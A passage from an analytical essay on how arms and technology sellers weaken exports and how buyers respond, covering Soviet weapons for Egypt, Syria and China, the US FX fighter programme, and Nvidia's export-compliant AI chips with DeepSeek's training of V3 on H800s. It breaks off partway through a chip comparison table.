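Quality was part of this dispute in that Egypt wanted a type of weapon that Moscow had withheld for fear of a war, and the right to use it. A better radar for the MiG-21 would have met neither demand. The expulsion also worked as a bargaining move. Egypt could not build the weapons it wanted, but Moscow made it a better offer to avoid losing its most important Arab client and the Mediterranean ports the Soviet navy used there.

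In the 1960s Egypt developed a light supersonic fighter, the Helwan HA-300, from a design by the German engineer Willy Messerschmitt. A prototype flew in 1964, but Egypt cancelled the project in 1969. One common explanation is that cheap Soviet MiG-21s were readily available, which would mean that an import displaced a domestic programme. But the 1967 war had also drained Egypt's finances, and Israel had put heavy pressure on the German engineers to leave, so it is hard to tell how much the MiG-21s contributed to the cancellation.

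Giving up the HA-300 left Egypt exposed when relations with Moscow broke down permanently. After the 1973 war Sadat turned towards Washington, and Moscow held back spare parts and refused to ease the terms on Egypt's debts. India, which made MiG-21s under licence, declined to help after the Soviets objected. In 1976 Sadat ended the friendship treaty with Moscow and closed Egypt's ports to the Soviet navy. China was able to give him engines and parts for Egypt's MiGs because Soviet engineers had taught the Chinese to build them in the 1950s.

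### Syria got better weapons by losing

In June 1982 Israel destroyed most of Syria's anti-aircraft missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in one afternoon, and by its own count shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft during the fighting. Syrian officials blamed their Soviet equipment, but Soviet officers faulted the Syrians, who had left missile batteries in the same positions for weeks and given Israel time to study their radars.

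Both complaints had some basis. Syria's fighters included the cut-down MiG-23MS, and its pilots faced an opponent with better radar and warning aircraft. It is less clear how far the tanks were at fault. Sandboxx's *In 1980 the US Army feared Russian tanks were invincible* reports that Israeli Merkava tanks defeated the T-72s in Lebanon, but accounts differ on how many Israel destroyed and whether tanks or missiles destroyed them. The article also notes that Moscow could excuse the result by blaming inferior export models and incompetent allies.

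Syria demanded more and better weapons, and Moscow supplied them. Early in 1983 it installed the SA-5, a long-range anti-aircraft missile that it had not exported before, and sent Soviet crews to operate it. Later that year it supplied the SS-21, a short-range ballistic missile much more accurate than the Scud. Syria also acquired the T-72A, the Soviet domestic version of the tank, probably in the years after the 1982 Lebanon war. Photographs from the Syrian civil war show many T-72As.

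The SA-5 was an older missile that the Soviet Union had deployed at home in the 1960s. Its range impressed Syria's neighbours, as did the presence of several thousand Soviet troops, whom Israel would risk killing in an attack. For Syria, a Soviet commitment to its defence was probably worth more than a newer missile would have been. But Syria had to give up control, since Soviet officers decided when to fire for roughly the first two years.

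Moscow improved its offers to Egypt and Syria without any sign that either was about to make the weapons itself. In Stafford and Trager's model, by contrast, a leader shares because the laggard might otherwise catch up. Egypt had leverage because it could change sides, and Syria had leverage because another defeat could embarrass Moscow.

### The missile that Moscow gave China

China's ballistic missile programme began with the R-2, a missile the Soviet Union had outgrown. The Soviet Union had itself developed the R-2 by learning from another country's older missile. After the Second World War, Soviet engineers studied the German V-2 with the help of captured German specialists and built a copy, the R-1. They then developed the R-2, which doubled the range to about 600 kilometres.

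In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to give China only two R-1 missiles, for teaching, and to train 50 students. In October 1957 the two governments signed a much more generous agreement, which promised China R-2s with their technical documents and a sample atomic bomb. Historians usually attribute the change to politics, because Nikita Khrushchev had just survived an attempt to remove him and wanted Mao Zedong's support in the communist movement. China had made too little progress in the intervening year to explain it.

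By October 1957, the R-2 was well behind the most advanced Soviet missiles. Soviet forces already had the R-5M, which could carry a nuclear warhead twice as far as the R-2 could fly, and the rocket that launched Sputnik that month was an intercontinental missile. The first R-2s reached Beijing by train that December, with about a hundred Soviet soldiers to teach Chinese crews to handle them.

Relations soured quickly. In June 1959 Moscow went back on its promise of a sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it withdrew all its advisers from China, about 1,400 people across every field. The missile specialists left in August. The flights that followed show how far China had already come:

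| Missile | Key Chinese flights | Approximate range | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-2 | September 1960 | 600 km | Soviet-made, with Chinese-made propellant |
| DF-1 | November 1960 | 600 km | Chinese-built copy of the R-2 |
| DF-2 | March 1962 (failed), June 1964 (succeeded) | 1,050 km | Enlarged missile developed in China |
| DF-2A | October 1966, with a live nuclear warhead | 1,200 km | Improved DF-2 |

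The hardware and documents helped most with the DF-1. Chinese factories had complete missiles to measure and drawings to work from, so they could concentrate on making parts accurately and finding substitutes for materials China did not produce. China flew a copy of the R-2 less than three years after receiving it. The DF-1 was of little use as a weapon because it had no nuclear warhead and its range was too short to reach American bases in Japan from most of China. It was valuable because China had to create factories, test sites and suppliers to build it.

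Training is harder to separate from the hardware because the two came together. Soviet instructors showed Chinese crews how to fuel and launch the missile, and Soviet specialists worked in the factories that were learning to make it. China launched an R-2 within a month of the specialists' departure in August 1960 and its own copy two months later, which suggests that the Chinese had already learned most of what they needed from them about the missile. But some of the most important training came from the United States. Qian Xuesen, who led the programme's scientific work, had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The United States held him for five years on suspicion of communism, then let him leave for China in 1955.

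Drawings of the Soviet R-2 missile gave China the right dimensions but did not show what would go wrong if someone changed them. The DF-2's designers kept much of the R-2's layout but made the missile longer and the engine more powerful. On its first flight, the DF-2 lost control and crashed about a minute after launch. The longer body had flexed, and the control system, designed as if the missile were rigid, could not compensate. The engine's structure was also too weak for the extra thrust. China took more than two years to correct the faults, and built facilities to test whole missiles on the ground before attempting another launch.

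Here the withdrawal probably delayed China, because Soviet engineers had already taken a similar step with the R-5 and might have warned against the mistake. Writers disagree about how much of the DF-2 was Chinese. It closely resembles the R-5 in shape and range, and some believe that the Soviet Union had handed over documents on that missile too. Others credit the design to Chinese engineers. The 1962 failure is some evidence that the DF-2 was not a straightforward copy, although China had struggled with many parts for which it had drawings.

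China was already seeking self-reliance in missiles before the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers. It had founded its missile research academy in October 1956, more than a year before the first R-2 arrived, and had never treated Soviet missiles as a substitute for its own. After the withdrawal, China could no longer wait for Moscow to supply something better. That mattered in 1961, when famine had emptied the treasury and Chinese leaders argued over whether the country could still afford missiles and an atomic bomb. They decided to continue. Engineers who favoured continuing could now argue that nobody else would supply China, which they could not have said while Soviet advisers were still there.

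China would very likely have built missiles without Soviet help, only later. The DF-3, which first flew at the end of 1966, had no direct Soviet model. Its propellants could stay in the tanks for long periods, unlike the liquid oxygen in the R-2. The gift of the obsolete R-2 perhaps saved China several years at the beginning, when it had the least experience and could learn the most from another country's design.

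A determined buyer could also learn to copy finished weapons that came without drawings, though this took longer. Around the late 1970s Egypt passed a few of its Soviet Scuds to North Korea, which flew its own version in 1984. By the usual account, North Korean engineers took the missiles apart and copied them, although some missile specialists suspect that the engineers had parts or advice from the Soviet Union. Moscow had sold the Scuds to Egypt to keep it loyal, but it lost Egypt as a client, and the missiles helped North Korea start its own missile industry.

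The Soviet Union licensed China to build the T-54 tank in the 1950s, and China later became a competitor in the arms market. When Moscow stopped arms deliveries to Iraq in 1980 over its invasion of Iran, Iraq bought large numbers of Chinese tanks descended from the T-54. Because China could supply tanks of an older Soviet design, a Soviet embargo was now much less of a threat to buyers content with them. Moscow still sold China advanced fighters in the 1990s, when it badly needed the money.

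## Did fighter jet sales satisfy buyers or help them build their own?

Developing a modern fighter jet takes more than ten years and billions of dollars, so a country's decision to start, shrink or abandon one usually leaves a clear record. Several countries made such a decision soon after the United States agreed or refused to sell them a jet. In Taiwan and Israel, American jets helped displace a domestic fighter, but both were American clients. China bought Russian fighters in the 1990s, kept its own programmes going and used the imports to speed them up.

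### The lesser jet that buyers accepted

In the 1960s and 1970s, many foreign buyers of American fighters were content with a weaker jet than the ones the US Air Force flew. The aircraft company Northrop used government money to develop the F-5, a light jet that was cheap to buy and easy to maintain. *Northrop's F-20 Tigershark* (Bessette, 1986) puts F-5 exports at more than 2,300, about 900 of them as military aid. Many of the buyers had previously flown second-hand American fighters that their mechanics struggled to maintain.

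The F-5 had little competition at first. The United States rarely offered these countries anything better, European alternatives were scarce, and the jet compared well with the older MiGs Moscow was exporting. No official document described it as second-rate. The US Air Force also flew some F-5s, but only for tests and to stand in for Soviet fighters in training.

### Carter's rule and its exception

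President Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 wanting to reduce arms sales. His order, in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–13* (1977), calls arms transfers "an exceptional foreign policy implement". According to Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*, Carter capped the value of new sales and barred companies from developing or significantly modifying advanced weapons solely for export. NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand were exempt. The ban was a serious problem for Northrop, whose customers would soon need a jet that could face the newer MiG-23.

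In January 1980 Carter made an exception for fighters and let companies develop an "intermediate" export fighter, the FX. Its cost and performance would fall between those of the F-5E, the latest F-5, and the F-16, one of the US Air Force's newest jets. The FX was mainly for defending the buyer's airspace, so its range and bomb load had to stay well below those of the best American fighters. It also had to be hard to upgrade without American approval. Carter's officials hoped it would keep countries from asking for the F-16, but they offered no money and guaranteed no orders. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that the market was too small.

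Carter soon weakened the case for the FX. Eight days after the announcement, his national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), told the secretaries of state and defence in *Longer-Term Security Assistance to Egypt* that the president had approved F-16s for Egypt in principle. He added that Egypt could also have the FX if anyone developed it.

### What the two companies offered

General Dynamics, which made the F-16, offered a downgraded version called the F-16/79, with an older and less powerful engine. The engine reduced the jet's combat radius, the distance it can fly to a fight and still return, from about 930 kilometres to 740, according to *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986). It also made the jet less manoeuvrable at low altitude.

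Northrop started from the F-5E instead. Its F-5G replaced the older jet's two engines with a single, more powerful one from the Navy's F/A-18 fighter. Northrop's chief executive had asked his engineers for 80 percent of the F-16's capability at half the cost, according to Martin and Schmidt (1987), in *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark*. Their figures for engine thrust, with Kelly's for the rest, show where the two candidates stood:

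| | F-5E | F-5G | F-16/79 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine thrust (pounds) | 10,000 | 16,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 |
| Thrust divided by weight | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Maximum external load (pounds) | 7,000 | 7,000 | 15,200 | 20,450 |
| Top speed (Mach) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | Over 2.0 |

General Dynamics risked little on the F-16/79. Estimates of its spending range from $20 million to $50 million, and it was already selling the standard F-16 to NATO countries and Israel. It flew more than 100 demonstrations of the F-16/79 for foreign air forces. Bessette thinks these mostly increased demand for the standard F-16, because they introduced pilots to a very similar plane.

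Northrop bet far more on its jet, the F-5G. When it attracted no orders, the company added a new radar and other modern electronics, and in November 1982 it persuaded the Pentagon to rename the jet the F-20. The F-20 still had less range than the F-16 and carried less, but it could take off sooner after an alarm. In tests it needed 15 hours of maintenance for each hour in the air, compared with 34 for the F-16. Martin and Schmidt give the maintenance comparison little weight, because hand-picked mechanics maintained the F-20s, which never flew in bad weather, while the F-16's figure came from years of ordinary service. Even so, Bessette judged that the F-20 matched the latest F-16 in many respects, at a much lower price. The improved jet did not sell either, which suggests that quality was not the main obstacle.

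### Pakistan holds out for the F-16

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the Carter administration wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets and offered it A-7 attack aircraft and F-5 fighters. A former arms-sales official recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that General Zia-ul-Haq's government replied that these planes were too weak to be worth the risks of accepting American aid.

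Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 and that July replaced Carter's directive with a policy that treated arms sales as a way to strengthen America's friends (Reagan Library, 1981). James Buckley, the State Department official in charge of military aid, pressed for Pakistan to get the F-16. The Pentagon objected that new jets would take two and a half years to build, but Buckley persisted until it agreed to divert six from European orders. Pakistan turned down the F-5G, which had not yet flown. In November 1981 Congress let the deadline for blocking the sale of 40 F-16s pass, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US jet sale to Pakistan slides in past deadline* (1981).

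A year later Pakistan held out again, this time over the equipment inside the jets. An intelligence officer reported in the National Intelligence Council's secret memorandum *Pakistan* (1982) that Zia would not buy the F-16s without "USAF level radar". The Pentagon opposed supplying it, partly because analysts expected Pakistan to pass it on to China. The officer warned that if the arms deal collapsed, Washington would also lose its basis for talking to Zia about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Weaver (1982) reported in *F-16 delivery to Pakistan delayed* that the dispute held up the first delivery just before Zia's state visit to Washington. The Reagan administration then backed the sale with the advanced equipment despite the CIA's warnings about China, according to the National Security Archive. The first six jets arrived in January 1983.

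Pakistan could not have built a comparable fighter. It had leverage because it bordered Afghanistan and Washington needed its help. Egypt had won better weapons from Moscow in a similar way.

### Why other buyers waited

Reagan also approved F-16s for South Korea and Venezuela in 1981. Bessette argues that Venezuela faced no convincing threat that required them, and that the sale was mainly a reward for a friendly government in a region that worried Washington. The sale made it hard to tell other countries that they did not need the F-16.

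Peru had shown interest in the F-16/79, and in August 1982 an American team went there to offer 26 of the jets. When the head of the Peruvian air force learned that the standard F-16 was not on offer, he cancelled his appointment with the team. Peru ordered French Mirage 2000s later that year. Australian Aviation's *Update* said that any country that bought the F-16/79 would have to ask itself why it had settled for a "detuned" F-16.

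Jordan's refusal was more calculated. Blose writes that Jordan might have wanted the F-20 eventually but feared that buying it first would hurt its chances of getting the F-16. In this situation, a lesser jet can be a bad purchase even if it is good value, because buying it shows that the buyer will settle for less. The buyer has even more reason to wait if it has just watched the seller give in to another buyer.

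Singapore ordered a small batch of F-16/79s. After the United States cleared the standard F-16 for Thailand, Singapore insisted on getting it too, and the United States agreed. NZPA-Reuter's *Singapore to get advanced fighter jets* reported the planned sale of eight F-16s with the standard engine.

By March 1984, the United States had sold more than 1,100 other fighters since announcing the policy, but no FX jets. It had turned down requests for advanced fighters from six countries and offered them the FX instead. By March 1986, it had cleared four of the six to buy the F-16. Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the government could discourage sales of advanced fighters but could not force anyone to buy the FX.

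The administration had tried making the FX a step towards the F-16. Its 1983 policy for the Persian Gulf let Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates buy an advanced fighter once they had learned to operate the FX. This dealt with Jordan's worry, since buying the lesser jet would now improve a country's chances of getting the better one. But it gave up the original aim of diverting demand from the F-16, and none of the three countries bought the FX.

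General Dynamics proposed selling an older generation instead. The US Air Force was moving to an improved model, the F-16C, so the company asked the government to reclassify the earlier F-16A as an FX fighter. The government kept the old categories and went on approving F-16As as exceptions. Buyers rejected the cut-down F-16 and accepted the aging F-16A, but this does not prove that they prefer old to cut-down, because the F-16A was also better than the cut-down version. However, William Schneider, who had succeeded Buckley at the State Department, told Congress that the most important reason countries gave for rejecting the FX was that the US Air Force did not fly it.

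The FX also failed for reasons unrelated to the downgrade. In 1981 Northrop expected to sell about 1,800 jets, but recession, debt and falling oil income left many of its customers short of money. By 1986, even the F-16 had sold only slightly over 200 jets outside NATO and Israel. France and other competitors often offered easier credit and were more willing to supply their best missiles. Two of Northrop's three F-20s crashed, although investigators found no fault in the aircraft.

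Northrop's last hope was the US Air Force, whose approval might have reassured foreign buyers. In October 1986 the Air Force decided to upgrade 270 F-16s it already owned. Time reported that Northrop gave up two weeks later, after spending $1.2 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Killing a Tigershark* blamed the Reagan administration for undercutting a company that had taken Washington at its word.

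Most countries on the FX list had no fighter programme that an import could have displaced. Pakistan acquired one after it lost its supplier. In October 1990 the United States stopped military aid over Pakistan's nuclear programme and withheld F-16s that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan had already explored building a light fighter with Chinese help, and in 1999 it agreed with China to develop the JF-17, which first flew in 2003. The sanctions made a supplier outside Washington's control much more attractive, though they were probably not the only reason, since the JF-17 was also cheap.

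### Taiwan cuts its own fighter after buying F-16s

Taiwan was Northrop's most promising customer for the F-5G and wanted about 150. Carter vetoed a sale in October 1978, and Reagan refused one in January 1982, largely to protect relations with Beijing. He instead offered to let Taiwan keep assembling F-5Es. Taiwan began developing its own fighter that year and later named it the Ching-kuo.

Washington would not sell Taiwan a new fighter, but it let American companies help Taiwan design one. General Dynamics worked on the airframe, and Garrett helped develop the engines. Taiwan adapted the radar from one that General Electric had developed for the F-20. The resulting fighter, the Ching-kuo, first flew in May 1989. It was a capable interceptor, but it had a short range and weak engines.

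Taiwan planned to build about 250 of its own Ching-kuo fighters. In September 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sell it 150 F-16s, and two months later France agreed to sell it 60 Mirage 2000s. Taiwan cut the Ching-kuo order to 130. This is the clearest case of a fighter import reducing a domestic programme, although the Ching-kuo's cost and weak engines also contributed to the cut. Taiwan had already paid for most of the development by then, so the imports saved it much less than they would have ten years earlier.

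The American offer probably had little to do with the Ching-kuo. China had just bought advanced Russian fighters, which strengthened the argument for arming Taiwan. Bush was also behind in his re-election campaign, and he announced the sale at the Texas factory that made the F-16.

Taiwan soon discovered the risk of relying on one supplier. From 2006 it tried to buy 66 newer F-16s, but the United States would not accept a formal request. The United States agreed to upgrade Taiwan's existing jets in 2011 and approved new ones only in 2019. Taiwan had no successor to the Ching-kuo ready during those years. But its engineers kept some of their skills in use and developed a jet trainer, based on the Ching-kuo, that first flew in 2020.

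### Israel cancels the Lavi

In 1967 France imposed an arms embargo on Israel and withheld 50 Mirage fighters it had ordered. Israel responded by building its own versions of the Mirage, the last of which, the Kfir, used an American engine. In 1980 Israel approved a new fighter, the Lavi, and eventually planned to build about 300. It first wanted a small, cheap attack jet, but the Lavi grew into something close to an F-16. The United States paid for much of the work, and Bessette pointed out in 1986 that Washington was supporting a potential competitor to its own exports.

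The Pentagon had turned against Israel's Lavi fighter by the time it first flew, on 31 December 1986. A Pentagon team under Dov Zakheim estimated that each jet would cost about $22 million, while Israel estimated around $15 million. American officials suggested alternatives, including more F-16s, and offered to let Israel spend some of its aid on other domestic projects if it cancelled the Lavi. On 30 August 1987 the Israeli cabinet voted 12 to 11, with one abstention, to cancel it. Israel ordered 60 more F-16s the following year.

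The F-16 made it easier for Israel to give up the Lavi, but it is hard to say how much. Senior Israeli officers feared that the Lavi would take money from everything else they needed. American aid was also paying for both jets, and the United States preferred the F-16. The vote to cancel the Lavi was so close that either consideration could have decided it. The United States would find it much harder to persuade a rival to give up a fighter that the rival was paying for itself.

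Israel would still have depended on the United States if it had not cancelled the Lavi, because the fighter had an American engine and many other American parts. Washington could have stopped production by withholding them. After the cancellation, Israeli companies went on developing radars, missiles and electronics, many of which Israel fitted to its American jets. American officials later suspected that Israel had passed Lavi technology to China for its J-10 fighter, which Israel denied.

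### South Korea develops the radar it could not buy

South Korea had assembled F-16s under licence and developed a supersonic trainer with Lockheed Martin, the American company that had taken over F-16 production. In 2001 South Korea's president announced plans for a Korean fighter. In 2014 the country agreed to buy 40 F-35s, the newest American fighter. In return, it asked Lockheed Martin for 25 technologies to use in its own jet.

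In 2015 the US government refused to release four of the fighter jet technologies South Korea wanted, which were for a radar that steers its beam electronically, an infrared sensor for finding other aircraft, a targeting camera and a system for jamming enemy radar. The refusal caused a scandal in Seoul, where critics doubted that Korean companies could develop the radar in time. But Korean researchers had already been working on this kind of radar for several years. The government's defence research agency and the company Hanwha Systems finished a prototype in August 2020, and the Israeli company Elta helped test the technology.

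The refusal therefore changed who made the radar, but the fighter programme was already under way. The jet, now called the KF-21, first flew in July 2022. South Korea has ordered 40 and wants 120 by 2032. It completed development flight tests in January 2026 and scheduled the first deliveries to its air force for the second half of the year.

South Korea kept developing its own fighter, the KF-21, even though its ally the United States sold it the F-35, a better jet than any it could build. One reason is that the two jets do different jobs. The KF-21 replaces old F-4s and F-5s, and South Korea can modify it and fit Korean weapons without asking permission for every change. South Korea also hopes to export the KF-21, but Hanwha builds its American-designed engines under licence, so Washington still has a say over exports.

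### China turns the Su-27 into the J-11B

China bought from a seller it could hope to overtake. In 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to sell China the Su-27, one of the best fighters in the world, and the first two dozen or so arrived in 1992. The export version, the Su-27SK, had some simpler electronics but was otherwise close to the jet that had entered Soviet service about seven years earlier. Russia's air force had almost stopped ordering aircraft, and the country's factories needed the income.

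In 1996 Russia licensed China to assemble 200 Su-27s as the J-11 at a factory in Shenyang, for about $2.5 billion. Russian factories sent kits, and the Shenyang factory gradually made more of the parts itself. The licence did not give China the technology to make the engines or the main electronics, and it barred China from exporting the jet. The first J-11s flew at the end of 1998, but quality problems delayed steady production until about 2000.

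China stopped taking Su-27SK kits around 2004, after roughly 100 aircraft. It complained that the jet was out of date because its radar did not work with newer missiles that home in on a target by themselves. Shenyang was by then working on the J-11B, which kept the Su-27's shape but had Chinese radar, electronics and missiles, and which entered service in about 2007. Russian officials accused China of copying, while Chinese officials stressed how much of the new jet was Chinese. Shenyang later based the J-16, a strike fighter, on the J-11B's two-seat version.

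The imports almost certainly saved China time. About 11 years passed between the licence and the J-11B's entry into service, while the J-10, which China began developing in the 1980s, took nearly 20 years. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Chinese industry was more experienced when it started on the J-11B. The purchases did not satisfy China, since it kept developing the J-10 throughout.

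China took much longer to build its own engines. The turbine blades in a fighter engine spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they need special alloys and fine internal channels for cooling air. An engineer can't learn how to cast thousands of durable blades just by measuring a finished one. China began developing its WS-10 engine in the 1980s, but many early J-11Bs still needed Russian engines. The WS-10 became reliable enough to equip the J-11B in large numbers only around 2010. China continued to put Russian engines in new J-10s and in the J-20, its first stealth fighter, until about 2020.

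Russia withheld engine technology, so China kept buying Russian engines long after it had stopped buying kits. Like the cautious seller in Choi's model of licensing, Russia kept back the core technology, although the airframe it licensed was hardly peripheral. Relying on Russian engines also gave China a strong reason to keep funding its own engine, the WS-10.

Russia also offered better jets as China caught up. In 2015 it agreed to sell China 24 Su-35s, a much more advanced version of the Su-27 with a better engine. China had reportedly wanted fewer, and Russia insisted on a larger order partly because it expected China to study whatever it bought. A minimum order can bring the seller more money, but it doesn't prevent the buyer from learning from what it buys.

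### How hard is a fighter to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (*International Security*, 2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that difficulties like China's with engines are now normal. They contrast China with Germany before the First World War. Germany matched Britain's new *Dreadnought* type of battleship within a few years, partly because German industry already had most of the skills it needed. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts, and a small change to one can cause trouble in many others. It also depends on software, which grew from about 1,000 lines in the American F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 stealth fighter.

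Much of the knowledge needed to make a fighter jet work never appears in the drawings. Engineers and technicians acquire it by finding and fixing faults, and it is spread across large teams that have worked together for years, so a spy can steal a design without gaining that knowledge. Gilli and Gilli concluded that China had struggled to match the F-22's stealth and engines with its J-20, even after extensive espionage.

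The Su-27 supports their argument about engines, because China had far more than stolen plans. It had complete engines to take apart and mechanics who maintained them every day, yet it still needed well over a decade to equip the J-11B with a Chinese engine. China had run into the same difficulty earlier, when it enlarged the Soviet R-2 missile.

But Gilli and Gilli asked whether China could match the best American fighter, and a buyer gains a great deal from copying something less advanced. The J-11B was a good fighter, though less advanced than the F-22. China has also built hundreds of J-20s since their article and now fits them with Chinese engines, so the delay they described was long but temporary. Whether such a delay protects a seller depends on how much the seller improves its own weapons in the meantime. Russia, short of money, introduced few new fighters in those years, and China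 overtook it in stealth aircraft.

### The fighter cases compared

| Buyer | What the seller offered | How far it lagged | Client or rival | Buyer's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru and Jordan | F-16/79 or F-20 | Same period as the F-16, but with less range and load | Clients | No comparable fighter programme; both refused the offer |
| Pakistan | F-16A, after it refused lesser jets | Hardly at all in 1981 | Client | Developed the JF-17 with China after the 1990 cut-off |
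| Taiwan | F-16A/B in 1992 | An older model than the F-16C, but with updated electronics | Client | Cut the Ching-kuo from about 250 to 130 |
| Israel | More F-16s, and freedom to spend aid at home | Current model | Client | Cancelled the Lavi |
| South Korea | F-35, without four technologies for its own jet | Current model | Client | Continued the KF-21 and developed its own radar |
| China | Su-27SK, then licensed assembly | About seven years after Soviet service began | Rival | Built the J-11B sooner and continued the J-10 |

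## How were Nvidia's chips for China cut down, and what could they still do?

Nvidia weakened its AI chips for China by slowing one part and leaving the rest alone, first after the American export rules of October 2022 and again after those of October 2023. A fighter jet is hard to weaken this selectively, because a poorer engine also reduces its range and agility. The first time, Nvidia slowed the links between chips, but a Chinese company still trained one of the world's better models. The second time, it cut the chip's arithmetic speed by 85 percent. This made training far more expensive, but the chip was still very good at running already trained models.

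### Arithmetic, memory and links

Using an AI model mostly means multiplying its weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Nvidia's AI chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs, do many thousands of these multiplications at once. A chip's arithmetic speed is the number of these operations it can perform each second.

A model's weights are too large to stay inside the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, so they sit in memory beside it and the chip fetches them each time it needs them. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do this. The largest models also need many chips, which constantly exchange partial results, so the speed of the links between them matters too.

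Training a model and running it place different demands on a chip. In training, developers feed the model huge batches of text, so the chip fetches a weight once and uses it for thousands of multiplications. Arithmetic and the links between chips usually limit the speed. A finished model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch the weights again for each token, and if it is serving a single user, it does very little arithmetic with them. Zhao, Deng and colleagues explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that memory access then becomes the main bottleneck. McGuire likewise says in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that training needs both fast arithmetic and high memory bandwidth, while memory bandwidth often matters more for running a model.

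### The 2022 rule and the slower links

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The government would normally refuse the licence. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the rule covered only chips that both scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic performance, on a scale the government had devised, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

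These thresholds closely matched Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was far above the first threshold and well above the second. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either number, and it chose to slow the links. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with links cut from 900 to 400. The H800 was also slower at very precise 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI hardly uses.

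There was some logic to limiting the links between chips, since fast links allow thousands of chips to train one model. But SemiAnalysis judged that the two variants performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the variants to China.

### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

In the best-documented use of these chips, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of that year. The main stage of training took less than two months. The whole run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That widely quoted figure excludes the cost of DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments.

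The design of DeepSeek's V3 reduces arithmetic but requires a lot of communication between chips. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token is sent to eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly moved between chips. Without optimization, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

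DeepSeek's engineers hid most of this delay by scheduling two streams of work at once, so that the chip calculated on one while the other's data travelled. They also limited each token to experts in at most four machines. A token that needed several experts in the same machine crossed the network once, and the links inside that machine then carried it to each of them. The engineers avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the calculation of a single layer across several chips, because it works badly without very fast links.

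DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplication in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which take twice the space and in theory run at half the speed. Because 8-bit numbers are less accurate, the engineers rescaled them in small groups and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the training error differed by less than 0.25 percent from that of 16-bit training.

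Only some of this was a response to the export rule. The 8-bit method saves money on any chip that supports it, and a cluster of H100s would have had the same slow network between its machines. Even after the cut, the H800's links inside each machine were about three times as fast as that network, so the links Nvidia had slowed were not the bottleneck for traffic between experts. DeepSeek also compensated by giving each chip its own network card.

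The workarounds used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores for communication instead of arithmetic during training, and DeepSeek had to write unusually low-level software. Nobody trained V3 on H100s for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the slower links delayed training. The delay was probably small, given how little communication time remained.

DeepSeek was more clearly short of chips. Its network design could in theory have connected 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to just over 2,000.

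### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 the American government dropped link speed as a test in its chip export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained that some chips not covered by the old rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around link speed.

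The new rule relied mainly on total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Multiplying by the length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it is working on shorter numbers. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with this rule, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit ones, and both give the same score:

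- **H20:** 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 296 × 8 = 2,368
- **H100:** 989 × 16 = 15,824

Any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. The H100 scored more than three times that limit, and the H20 scored less than half of it.

Nvidia kept its scores so far below 4,800 because the rule had a second test. A buyer could get around a limit on each chip by using more chips, so the rule also measured performance density, the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. CSET calls this a rough guide to how advanced a chip is. Chips with scores as low as 1,600 needed a licence if they were dense enough. Companies could export a band of chips below these to China only after notifying the government, which then had 25 days to object. A data centre chip fell into this band if it had a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density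 of at least 3.2.

The H20's processor covers 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. It therefore fell below both thresholds, but another 32 points on its score would have put it in the band. Under a numerical limit, the seller knows exactly how good the export version may be, and Nvidia used almost all of that allowance.

Nvidia slowed the H20 partly by switching off many of its cores. It has 78 working cores, compared with 132 in the fastest H100s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*. Losing those cores explains only a 41 percent drop in computing speed, less than the chip's total drop, so Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining cores. It restored the links between chips to 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer restricted them, and fitted more and faster memory than the H100 had.

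| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links (gigabytes per second) | Sold to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | Until the 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | Until the 2023 rule |
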